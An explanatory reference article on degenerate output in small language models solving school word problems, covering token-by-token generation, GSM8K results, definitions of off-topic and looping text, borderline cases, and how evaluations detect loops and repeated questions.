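# Degenerate output in small language models: off-topic text and repeated questions when solving word problems

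## How a small model writes out a solution

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output is degenerate when the model stops working on its task and either leaves the subject or repeats itself without progress. This is easy to spot when a small model, here one with up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), tries to solve a school word problem. Instead of solving it, the model may copy the question again and again, invent a new exercise, wander to another topic, or write the same step until the software cuts it off. A wrong answer from a miscalculation is a different failure, because the model still attempted the problem.

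*Fine tuning gpt-neo 2.7B with Lora on GSM8K* is an undated post on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It compares how GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older model with 2.7 billion parameters, handled one problem before and after a user trained it further on GSM8K, a standard collection of school word problems. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three at breakfast, bakes with four, and sells the rest at a farmers' market for $2 each. The task is to find how much she makes at the market each day. She has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs to sell, so she makes 9 × $2 = $18.

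The printed output of the original GPT-Neo consists of three copies of the question, the last of which breaks off at the word "farmers". (The first copy may be the user's prompt, which common software prints before the model's text.) After the extra training, the model wrote four numbered steps and a final answer of 4. Three of the steps restate parts of the question, the fourth puts Janet's income at $16, and no line contains a calculation. The answer was wrong, and the trained model solved only about 2–3% of the test problems, but unlike the original model's output, its reply had the form of a solution and reached an answer.

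### One token at a time

Language models read and write tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs* calls this procedure autoregressive generation.

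GPT-Neo only continues text. *GPT-Neo 2.7B*, EleutherAI's description of the model, gives its core function as "taking a string of text and predicting the next token". EleutherAI, a research group, released the model in March 2021 after training it on 420 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text that the group had assembled. For a model trained this way, answering a question is one of many ways to continue a text, and repeating the question is another.

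Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, just like the user's words. If the model has written that Janet has 9 eggs left, it can multiply that 9 by 2 in the next step, but if it has written 8 by mistake, it will probably use 8 instead. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe et al., 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K, observed that models generating text this way had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable. Some newer models do go back over their work, but they do it by writing more tokens. A copied question also becomes part of the input, and one copy makes the next more likely, for reasons explained in "Repeating the question".

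How the software picks a token from the scores depends on a setting called temperature. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The name of this function is softmax. Suppose that only two tokens are in play and that their scores differ by 1. At T = 1 the better one is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the other, which gives 73% and 27%. At T = 0.5 the division doubles the difference, the ratio rises to e² ≈ 7.4, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, ran small models at T = 0.3, where the same two tokens would get about 97% and 3%.

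As the temperature T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. Evaluators call this greedy decoding, or temperature 0, and it should give the same text every time for the same prompt. Raising the temperature makes lower-ranked tokens, including bad ones, more likely to be chosen, but doesn't change the order of the scores.

### How a reply ends

Nothing in this procedure says when to stop, so a reply needs some way of ending.

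The model can end its reply by producing a stop token, which means "end of text". Like every other token in the vocabulary, the stop token has its own score, and it ends the reply only if the software picks it. In the training text of a base model such as GPT-Neo, this token typically appears at the ends of whole documents, which are not necessarily where an answer to a question ends.

The evaluator can also choose a stop string, such as "Question:", and have the software cut the reply off when that string appears. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, part of the documentation of a software project for training models, describes how the software converts the tokens back to text as they arrive and searches the text for the string. The model doesn't decide where the reply is cut, but the cut can change its score, as "How evaluations detect it" explains.

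If neither a stop token nor a stop string ends the reply, it runs until it reaches the token limit. An example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* sets this limit at 50 new tokens, while Powers and colleagues allowed 16,384. GPT-Neo's last copy of the duck problem broke off in the middle of the phrase "farmers' market", where a stop token or stop string is unlikely, so a token limit probably ended it. If so, the model would have continued copying under a higher limit.

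On slow hardware, a reply that fails to stop can take a long time. *From Data to Device* (2026) presents a German-first model with 2.7 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-Neo, and gives its speed on several phone chips. A fast chip produced about 21 tokens per second and a slower one about 4.4. At the slower rate, a worked solution of 50 tokens takes about eleven seconds, while a loop that ran to a limit of 16,384 tokens would take about an hour.

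### Solved examples and written working

A base model continues whatever text it receives, so users write prompts whose most likely continuation is an answer. The forum user put "Question:" before the duck problem and "Answer: Let's think step by step." after it. The prompt included no example answer.

A few-shot prompt supplies such examples. It gives several solved problems, each in the form "Question: ... Answer: ...", then the new problem with its answer left blank. One of the solved problems might be a GSM8K exercise printed by Cobbe and colleagues, in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them. The answer would show the working: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 / 16 = 6 each. After several such examples, a model that is good at continuing patterns will tend to write a few lines of arithmetic and a number. Continuing the same pattern after the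 number means writing another "Question:", which is one source of the off-topic text described in later sections.

Writing out the steps helps a model reach the right answer. Cobbe and colleagues trained two versions of a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, one with the full written solutions and one with only the final answers. The version that wrote out its steps solved 20.6% of the test problems, while the version that gave only the answer solved 5.2%. A likely reason is that everything the model writes becomes part of its input. Once it has written "9 eggs", it needs only one multiplication to finish, whereas a model that must answer immediately has to do the whole calculation before its first token. However, a longer reply has more places where the model can go wrong or start to repeat itself.

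### Base, instruction-trained and reasoning models

GPT-Neo is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Most models that people use have also had instruction training, in which the developer trains the base model on requests paired with good replies. *From Data to Device* describes this data as instruction–response pairs, some curated by people and others generated. Each reply in the data ends, so the model gets practice at answering and then stopping. People who call a model "poorly aligned" because it ignores a question or replies without addressing it often mean that it lacks this training, and this reference uses the phrase in that sense.

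A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of working before its answer, often with checks and second attempts. eWeek's *MiniCPM5-2B Tops Larger AI Models in OpenBMB Tests* (2026) dates MiniCPM5-2B, a small reasoning model with 2.5 billion parameters, to 7 September 2026. Its developer, OpenBMB, has published versions from several stages of training, so anyone can compare them. The base version was trained only to predict the next token. A later version was also trained on 400 billion tokens of sample replies, many of them with long working. For the final release, OpenBMB trained specialist copies by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful replies, and then distilled them back into one model by training it to match the specialists' predictions.

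Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, can run with or without writing out long working before its answer. Powers and colleagues turned the working off after preliminary runs in which it could use up much of the token limit before the model reached the line for its final answer.

### GSM8K and where small models stand

GSM8K contains about 8,500 problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. In 2021, these problems were hard for any language model. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers estimated that a model with ordinary training on the full set would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% accuracy.

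Leading models mastered such problems, and far harder ones, long ago. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME and HMMT, two competitions for strong high school students, and that these contests are now useful mainly for testing smaller models. Failure on a problem like Janet's therefore matters mainly for small models. These can run on local hardware, and Powers and colleagues name privacy, cost and accessibility as the usual reasons for using them. Their three models needed only about 4 GB of graphics memory on one workstation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that flagship phones can now run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters, and that Apple's own model for the iPhone has about 3 billion. Developers who use such models encounter faults that large models seldom show. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes putting small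 models into a phone app, mentions replies that break off in the middle of a token and data in the wrong format.

Small models' scores on GSM8K vary very widely. *MobileMoE* (2026) tested several models under the same conditions, with eight solved examples in the prompt and greedy decoding. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of these models solved.

| Model | Parameters | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
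|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.27 billion | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.36 billion | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.75 billion | 44.1 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 billion | 2.3 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | 7.3 | 46.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.5 billion | 38.6 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.9 billion | 65.3 | 61.3 |

The best small model in the comparison, Jet-Nemotron-2B, scored 78.3% on GSM8K with 2 billion parameters. The 2021 estimate was that a model would need five million times as many to reach a similar score. Developers now test reasoning models of this size on harder problems. OpenBMB, for example, reports 86.5% on the 2026 AIME for MiniCPM5-2B and does not list a GSM8K result.

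Model size explains only part of the spread in scores. The base version of Qwen3.5 0.8B solved nearly twenty times as many problems as the larger Gemma 3 1B. In a user's home test, *LFM2.5-230M beats LFM2.5-350M on GSM8K?*, the smaller model scored 29.7% and the larger 24.6%. Training material can also make a large difference at a fixed size. *TinyGSM* (2023) raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 44.6% to 68.2% by training it on synthetic word problems with solutions written in Python code.

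Instruction training raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B by more than 35 points each but lowered that of Qwen3.5 2B by four. Accuracy figures can't show whether the large gains came from models answering instead of rambling, because a copied question and a subtraction error both score zero. Phi-3 3.8B, a Microsoft model, got 2.5% on the Grade 8 problems that Powers and colleagues set, about as low as the forum user's GPT-Neo, while Qwen3 4B got 78.3%. The scoring program still found a final answer in most of Phi-3's replies, and Powers and colleagues attributed the low score to wrong answers, though they noted that the prompt format may have hurt the model.

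## What counts as degenerate output

Two tests separate degenerate output from an ordinary wrong answer. Text passes the relevance test if it bears on the problem the user set. It passes the progress test if it does something the solution needs and the reply hasn't already done, such as working out a quantity or checking a result. A wrong step can pass both tests. For example, a model that writes that Janet has 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 eggs left to sell has made a mistake, but in a step the solution needed.

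Output is degenerate when a stretch of it fails either test. Most solutions contain a sentence or two that adds nothing, which is harmless, so a stretch fails the progress test only when it continues for longer than that without advancing the solution.

Researchers who label the steps of machine-written solutions use similar tests. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also moved towards the solution, and all other steps were negative. In an early phase, solutions built one step at a time from acceptably labelled steps often got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. Correctness and progress therefore need separate checks, because a solution may make little progress even when each step is sensible.

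*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) rates a step's validity and its progress separately. A valid step still gets a negative label if it is clearly "repetitive, irrelevant, or unproductive". Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 labels, and both accepted 88 of the 100 positive ones and 85 of the 100 negative ones. People can apparently apply such tests fairly consistently, although the sample left out neutral steps, where disagreement is most likely. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a coarser scheme that labels incorrect steps, off-topic steps and circular reasoning all as "BAD", so its labels can be used to find where a solution first goes wrong but not why.

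### The forms it takes

Text that fails the relevance test is off-topic, and it can appear anywhere in a reply. A model runs on when it answers and then continues with something else, typically a new exercise. It can also drift before it answers, for instance by discussing the health benefits of eggs before working out Janet's sales. Sometimes off-topic text replaces the answer. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 open models on variants of GSM8K problems. It includes a category for replies that contained only blank space and, in some cases, "Q:", the marker that began each question in the prompt. A model that writes "Q:" here has started a new question without answering the old one.

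Repeating the question passes the relevance test but fails the progress test, because the copy contains only what the user already supplied. For example, GPT-Neo produced three copies of the duck problem.

In an exact loop, the model repeats the same words or symbols. Długosz and colleagues give an example from gemma-2b, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, which they had asked to solve a problem by writing a short Python function. The model began with sensible variable names, then made each name longer than the last, until it was repeating "total_sum_3_pay" over and over within a single name.

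In other loops, the model repeats an idea in different words. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes two such loops from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from the AIME competition. In one problem, the letters A to L are paired into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings. It then worked out again and again, in different words, that each word is a sorted pair, before repeating one sentence to that effect word for word without end.

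In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found the same order of events in two larger reasoning models. They averaged the model's internal activations over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 groups, so that sentences with similar content tended to share a group. The sentences were cycling through the same few groups before a loop became visible in the text, while their wording still differed.

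The other AIME problem that Pipis and colleagues describe asks about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly split this into divisibility by 2 and by 11, but made a mistake with the 11 and reached a contradiction. It then started again and repeated the same mistake and contradiction several more times. The model moved forward within each round, so a single round looks like an ordinary wrong solution, and the lack of progress is visible only when the rounds are compared.

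Repetition can also be correct. Written as a decimal, 1/7 is 0.142857142857..., so a model that has to give thirty digits must repeat itself. Duan and colleagues faced this difficulty because their test set, LoopBench, includes long division and square roots. They limited every problem to at most 500 digits, and counted repeating digits as a loop only if the repetition ran past 500 tokens.

### Ordinary failures and long solutions

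The table gives invented replies to the duck problem, none of which is degenerate. The correct answer is $18.

| Reply | Description |
|---|---|
| 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, so Janet makes $16. | Wrong calculation |
| 16 − 3 = 13, so Janet makes $26. | Misread problem: the model overlooked the four eggs for baking |
| Janet also sells a duck for $10, so she makes $28. | Hallucination: the problem mentions no such sale |
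| I can't help with this problem. | Refusal |
| A paragraph about each subtraction, then $18. | Wordiness |
| $18, then a check that works back from $18 to 16 eggs. | Long working that makes progress |

Hallucination is the hardest of these to separate from degenerate output, because researchers define it broadly. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard definition, "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which also covers some off-topic text. But a copied question is degenerate even though it is faithful to its source, and a model can hallucinate while still working on the problem. In one of the paper's examples, Zoe has 42 bottles of water, drinks "some of them" and buys 30 more. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model invented the assumption that she drank half, then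 used it to work out an answer, 42 / 2 + 30 = 51.

Sun and colleagues also checked by hand how often five models wrote something unrelated to the question. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA did so on 68 of the 5,200 questions, or about 1.3%, and GPT-3.5 did so on three. The study was measuring something else, so they treated these replies as noise.

A refusal contains no solution, but it stays on topic, and the model stops after declining instead of repeating itself. If the model repeated its refusal until it reached the token limit, that would be a loop.

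Length is also a poor guide to whether output is degenerate. A wordy reply adds little with each sentence but still reaches an answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and some of them repeat earlier work. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) sorts the paragraphs of this reasoning by purpose and labels as "Verify" those that check a result, for example by putting it back into the original problem. A check produces no new quantity, but it counts as progress because it can expose a mistake, whereas running the same check for the tenth time reveals nothing new.

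The relevance test applies to the model's output, not to the problem it is given. Suppose the duck problem also mentioned that two of the eggs Janet sells are brown. A model that subtracted them would get 7 × $2 = $14. The detail is irrelevant and using it is a mistake, but the whole reply is still an attempt at Janet's problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues, who created the GSM-Symbolic benchmark that Długosz and colleagues retested, wrote a set of problems with irrelevant clauses of this kind. A model can score low on these problems even if all its replies stay on topic.

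### The car-hire reply

One reply in Długosz and colleagues, from Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter model phi-2, is harder to classify under the definition than any copied question. In the problem, Liam hires a luxury car from 3 PM to 9 PM and gets one hour free, so he pays for five hours. The first paid hour costs $13, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". If every later hour costs twice as much as the first, he pays 13 + 4 × 26 = $117. If the price doubles every hour, he pays 13 + 26 + 52 + 104 + 208 = $403.

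phi-2 doubled the price from each hour to the next. It priced the first five paid hours correctly for that reading, and it then only had to add them up. Instead it priced a sixth hour, a seventh and an eighth, and it was still going in the forty-sixth when the text broke off partway through a number. It never added the prices or gave an answer.

Phi-2 made arithmetic errors, but they aren't why the reply failed, because a correct table of 46 prices would have been just as useless. For the twelfth hour it doubled $13,112, though the eleventh should have cost $13,312. For the fifteenth it doubled $104,896 and got $2,087,328, about ten times too much. By the thirty-seventh hour it was doubling roughly 4.1 quintillion dollars and getting 0.8 quintillion, so the price went down.

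Every sentence in the reply is about the price of Liam's car, so the reply passes the relevance test. A search for long repeated passages would probably miss the problem, because every sentence names a new hour and nearly all have new numbers. The reply fails the progress test because the hire lasted six hours and no solution needs a price for any later hour. Phi-2 prices forty more in a loop where only the numbers change. The sixth price is already a mistake, because one hour was free. But if phi-2 had stopped there and added up the prices, it would have given an ordinary wrong answer, $819.

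The extra prices bring the answer no closer even if phi-2 misread the problem and took the hire to have no end, because a hire without an end has no total. Długosz and colleagues likewise describe the model as lost in a "potentially infinite loop of operations". Among the errors they counted, however, plain wrong numbers were far more common (see "How evaluations detect it").

### Other borderline replies

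Suppose a model solves the duck problem, gives $18, and then writes a new exercise about a boy with twelve marbles. The reply contains both a correct answer and degenerate output, because the new exercise is off-topic. An accuracy score doesn't show that both are present, and it may count the reply as wrong if the scoring program takes its number from the marble exercise.

Restating the question once before solving it is usually harmless and can help. Długosz and colleagues tested eight models on 5,000 variants of 100 GSM8K problems, with names and numbers changed. They gave each model worked examples in two formats, one that went straight to the calculations and one that first listed the given quantities and the quantity to find. Seven of the eight models scored higher with the lists, and phi-2 rose from 37.0% to 46.0%. The base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 16.6% to 13.2%. The format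 with lists also had headings and a slightly different instruction, so the restated quantities may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a list gives the model quantities to use in its calculations, whereas repeating it adds nothing new.

GPT-Neo's reply to the duck problem after its extra training is better described as a very poor solution than as question repetition. It is a more borderline case because it mostly restated the problem, but its steps covered different parts of the problem, and it then gave an answer and ended.

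Models sometimes answer that the problem is faulty. In another example from Długosz and colleagues, a conference starts with 29 engineers and 15 artists, a quarter of the people leave, and 27 engineers stay. Eleven people left, two of them engineers, so nine artists left and six remain. Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly calculated that 11 people had left. It then calculated the number of departing artists as 11 − 27 = 16, where both the method and the subtraction are wrong, and found that 15 − 16 = −1 artists remained. Its output ended by stating that the question must contain an error and giving the final answer as unknown.

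Mistral-7B-Instruct produced similar output for a problem about toys. A child has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, 238 toys in all. The known toys add up to 148, which leaves 90 balls. The model calculated the sum as 158 and subtracted 238 to get −80. Its output attributed the negative result to a fault in the problem statement.

Neither reply is degenerate. Both models worked on the problem, rejected a negative number of artists or balls as impossible, and stopped. The check was useful, but their conclusion was wrong because the error was in their own arithmetic.

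A reply that says a problem cannot be answered passes the relevance test, whether it is right or wrong, because it is a conclusion about the problem. It is the right reply to half of the 5,200 questions that Sun and colleagues assembled, which have no definite answer because the researchers removed a fact or added an impossible one. A model can also give this reply wrongly without making an arithmetic error. Told that Jack received 3 emails in the afternoon, 6 in the morning and 10 in the whole day, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote that it could not determine how many came in the evening, although the answer is 1.

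### Where the term comes from

The word "degeneration" comes from research on open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used it for "output text that is bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops". They had GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than 0.8 billion parameters, continue passages of ordinary prose, such as the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns.

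GPT-2's output depended greatly on how the software chose the tokens. With beam search, which tracks several continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds, GPT-2 wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. With pure sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, it wrote about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor who had been talking to Sky News. Holtzman and colleagues called the sampled text incoherent and almost unrelated to its context. Their use of "degenerate" therefore covered both repetitive text and text that drifts off topic.

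Later researchers mostly used "degeneration" to mean repetition. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) focused on repeated phrases and the overuse of common words. They counted repeated n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. With greedy decoding, an average of 43% of the n-grams in their model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. In 2023, Li, Lan and colleagues described the whole problem in *Repetition In Repetition Out* as "generating repetitive and dull loops".

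These researchers judged a continuation mainly by how closely it resembled human writing, which is the wrong standard for a word problem. A good solution is dull and uses the same few words and numbers in every line. A new exercise after the answer may be varied, fluent and very like the exercises that people write. It would be an excellent continuation of a page of exercises, but it is off-topic text in a reply to someone who asked about Janet's ducks. The progress test also has no clear counterpart in open-ended prose, where there is no solution to advance.

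Holtzman and colleagues distinguished open-ended generation from directed generation, such as translation, in which the input largely determines the output. They considered repetition less of a problem in directed generation. Word problems fall between the two because the answer is fixed but the model has to compose the working itself, which leaves plenty of room for loops.

The term has since spread to tasks with one right output. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which is about small models that read text in images, uses "text degeneration" for repetitive or generic sequences and for loops that can continue indefinitely. Duan and colleagues prefer a separate name, "circular reasoning", for the loops of reasoning models. They argue that these loops differ from simple repetition because the text the model has just written serves as a premise for writing it again. This distinction is about the cause of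 the loops, and both kinds are degenerate by the progress test.

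## How evaluations detect it

Most evaluations of word problems check only whether the final number in a reply matches the reference answer, which can't distinguish degenerate output from an ordinary mistake. To learn how often a model stops working on the problem, an evaluator has to check for degenerate output separately. A program can easily count repeated text, though it misses some loops, while a person usually has to read the replies to find off-topic text. The scoring program can also cut off part of a reply or misread it, which may hide degenerate output or make a good solution look like a failure.

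### Counting repeated text

Welleck and colleagues measured repetition with a score called seq-rep-n, the share of n-grams in a text that duplicate an earlier one:

seq-rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

Suppose a model writes "Janet has nine eggs left to sell at the farmers' market today" five times in a row. The sentence has 12 words, so the reply has 60. A four-gram can start at any word except the last three, which gives 57 four-grams. Only 12 of them are different, because they repeat with each copy. The score is 1 − 12/57 = 0.79. One copy would score 0, two would score 0.43, and ten would score 0.90. The score approaches 1 as the loop continues.

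The choice of n matters because single words recur in all normal text. In the human-written passages that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of tokens had already appeared in the previous 128. A solution to a word problem about eggs repeats "eggs" and the equals sign even more often. Longer runs of words seldom recur by chance, so their repetition is a better sign of a loop.

The repetition score has several weaknesses on word problems. One is that it compares the reply only with itself, so a reply that copies the question once and stops scores close to 0. To catch a single copy, an evaluator has to compare the reply with the question, for example by counting how many of the reply's four-grams also occur there. All of an exact copy's four-grams occur in the question, while none of those in a line such as "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" do.

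An average repetition score can also be misleading. If four of a model's ten replies are almost pure repetition and score 0.99, and the other six score 0.05, the average is 0.43. A model whose ten replies all repeat themselves moderately can have the same average, although a user would find the two models very different.

Loops in which the numbers change are even harder to catch. Phi-2's car-hire reply priced forty hours too many, in sentences like "The fifth paid hour is $104 × 2 = $208." If that sentence is split at spaces, only three of its ten words change from one sentence to the next, "fifth" and the two prices. But at most three unchanging words appear in a row, as in "paid hour is", so nearly every four-gram contains something new and seq-rep-4 is close to 0. Using three-grams raises the score only to about 0.2.

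### Setting a threshold for loops

To measure what share of replies contained a loop, Pipis and colleagues counted a reply from a reasoning model as looping if some 30-gram occurred in it at least 20 times. For instruction-trained models, which write shorter replies, the threshold was 10. They generated 20 replies to each of 60 AIME problems at each temperature. They also switched off the repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once the model has used them, because it would have interfered with the effect they were studying.

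If a loop repeats every p tokens, so does each 30-gram in it, and the 20th occurrence of the first 30-gram ends after 19p + 30 tokens. A 12-token sentence must therefore repeat for 19 × 12 + 30 = 258 tokens, or more than 21 copies, before this rule flags it. With the threshold of 10, it must repeat for 138 tokens. These figures assume that the program counts tokens; if it counts words, they apply to words.

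A repeated question takes longer to reach the threshold than a repeated sentence because it is longer. A model that copies a 60-token question must write 1,170 tokens before the 20th occurrence is complete, or 570 before the 10th. GPT-Neo wrote fewer than three full copies of the duck problem, so neither version of the rule would flag its reply. If an evaluation stops replies at 512 tokens, neither version can flag a repeated 60-token question.

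The token limit also keeps the rule from finding some long loops. Pipis and colleagues gave reasoning models 30,000 tokens, so a loop can't reach 20 occurrences if each round is longer than about 1,577 tokens. They gave one instruction-trained model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, only about 3,000 tokens, so a loop can reach ten occurrences only if each round is shorter than about 330 tokens.

The researchers chose a strict rule because looser ones flagged ordinary working as loops. The table gives the percentage of greedy-decoded replies that different rules counted as loops, for the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B and the larger model that wrote its training text, QwQ-32B.

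| Rule | OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram at least 10 times | 84 | 49 |
| 10-gram at least 20 times | 59 | 16 |
| 10-gram at least 40 times | 38 | 6 |
| 30-gram at least 20 times (the rule they used) | 30 | 4 |
| 30-gram at least 60 times | 27 | 3 |

Pipis and colleagues read replies that the loosest rule flagged and their own rule did not. Nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression, (33/(2√14))y. A long solution can contain that expression ten times while still making progress. The small model loops more than its teacher under every rule in the table, but the percentages depend on the threshold, so a loop rate of 84% in one study and 30% in another could describe the same replies.

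A very high threshold can miss loops with long rounds. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, another reasoning model, the share of replies counted as looping fell from 37% to 22% when the researchers required 60 occurrences instead of 20. Some of the replies no longer counted may have contained such loops. If a round takes 500 tokens, the 60th occurrence ends 29,530 tokens after the loop begins, so a loop that began more than a few hundred tokens into the reply would reach the token limit first.

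The threshold for instruction-trained models is easier to reach, which should make them appear to loop more. But Pipis and colleagues found that some of these models looped far less than reasoning models from the same families, so the difference in thresholds can't explain that result. Some of the instruction-trained models had lower token limits, which might explain part of it.

Reading the extra replies tested whether the looser rule raised false alarms, but it did not show how many loops both rules missed. Both would miss Phi-2's car-hire reply, because any stretch of 30 tokens in it contains at least part of a new number. Loops that change their wording can also escape detection. When OpenThinker3-1.5B worked on the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, it returned to the same contradiction about half a dozen times, which would have been too few for the rule even if the wording had been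 identical. The model then made a different mistake, which let it leave the loop and start counting cases. A rule designed to detect endless repetition is poorly suited to such temporary loops, although they waste tokens and can determine how the solution ends.

### Testing for progress

A more direct test is to check whether the text contains something the solution needs. Pipis and colleagues tried this on one reply, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B was pairing the letters A to L and got stuck on how to spell a two-letter word. They cut the reply just before its final loop and had the model write 50 new continuations of 2,000 tokens each. They gave GPT-5 a list of insights that would advance the solution and asked it whether each continuation contained at least one. One such insight is that if the alphabetically last word contains G, no pair can consist of two letters from H to L, because that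 pair's word would come after the word with G. "Loops that start when the next step is hard" gives the results.

This test can detect a lack of progress however much the wording changes. It takes more work than counting n-grams because someone has to write a list of insights for each problem, and GPT-5 may overlook a useful step that isn't on the list. Duan and colleagues instead grouped sentences by the model's internal activations, which requires no list but does require access to the model's internals.

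Word problems at the level of GSM8K would suit a test that checks replies for a list of expected quantities, because their solutions are short. For the duck problem, the list needs only the 9 eggs left to sell and the $18 they bring in. A reply of several hundred tokens that contains neither has probably made no progress. But it could also be a real attempt with a mistake in the first subtraction, so an evaluator would have to check whether the reply tries to calculate each quantity, as well as whether it gets the right value.

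### Replies that reach the token limit

The share of replies that reach the token limit is simpler to measure. The evaluator only needs to record whether each reply ended with a stop token, at a stop string or at the limit. This measure doesn't depend on wording, so it would catch an exact loop, a reworded loop or a loop like phi-2's, if the loop lasted until the limit.

The share of cut-off replies includes both endless loops and long working that needed more space. A model such as Qwen3 4B, with its long working turned on, may still be making progress when the software cuts it off. Raising the limit helps to separate the two cases, because only useful working eventually ends. The share therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the limit.

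Some degenerate replies are too short to reach the length limit. A model may write only a blank line and a stop token, or it may solve the duck problem, add one exercise about marbles and stop. Counting these replies requires a different measure.

Recording how replies end also shows which ones contain both a correct answer and a loop. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning, a larger reasoning model, often found and presented the answer, then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." A scoring program might mark such a reply correct, even though the user would have to wait for it to end.

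### Checking for off-topic text by hand

Counting n-grams doesn't help much in detecting off-topic text, because whether a sentence is relevant to a problem depends on its meaning. Sun and colleagues' hand check covered all 5,200 problems in UMWP, their 2024 collection of answerable and unanswerable problems. The five models they checked were relatively weak within their series.

| Model | Replies with unrelated text | Share of 5,200 |
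|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 72 | 1.38% |
| Llama-7b | 68 | 1.31% |
| Llama2-7b | 39 | 0.75% |
| Claude-1 | 7 | 0.13% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 3 | 0.06% |

The first two models differ by only four replies, which could easily be chance, but the gap between them and the last two is too large to be chance. In the table, off-topic text at first seems rare even in weak models, at fewer than 15 cases per thousand replies.

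That conclusion may not hold for the models covered here. The smallest model of known size had 7 billion parameters, near the upper end of what counts as small in this report, and models with fewer than 3 billion may behave differently. Sun and colleagues also counted only unrelated text. A copied question is related to the problem, so a model could have copied questions hundreds of times without affecting the table. They don't explain how they treated replies that answered the problem and then moved on to another exercise. They also don't give separate figures for the answerable and unanswerable halves, although a problem with no answer might make a model more likely to go off topic.

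The automatic scoring in the same study would have missed these replies. UMWP tests whether a model recognises that a problem has no definite answer. The scoring program compared short stretches of each reply with 24 sentences such as "The answer is unknown" and looked for formulas containing a variable. If it found neither a match nor such a formula, it recorded that the model had treated the problem as answerable. A paragraph about the weather would therefore usually count as a hallucination if the problem was unanswerable, but would not be penalised if the problem was answerable, because the program's verdict would match the correct label.

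Such a program can agree well with people overall and still fail on off-topic text. Sun and colleagues compared its classifications with human ones on 520 problems, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.757 for Llama-7b, which they considered good. But if about 1% of replies are off-topic, a sample of 520 contains about five of them, and overall agreement would barely change even if the program misclassified them all.

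### How the scoring program finds an answer

Degenerate output can affect a model's measured accuracy, even when accuracy is all an evaluator wants to measure. Replies to word problems are free text, so a program has to extract the model's answer. Długosz and colleagues used a common two-step rule. Each of the eight solved examples in their prompts ended with "The final answer is" and a number, so the program first searched the reply for that phrase followed by a number. If it found no match, it took the last number in the reply.

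Taking the last number as the answer works well when the model stops after solving the problem, but it fails when the model keeps writing. For example, a model might correctly write "9 × 2 = 18" for the duck problem and then add "Question: A boy has 12 marbles and finds 5 more. How many does he have now?" The last number is now 5, so the program marks a correct solution wrong. The stop string "Question:" prevents this by cutting off the reply before the new question, which leaves 18 as the last number.

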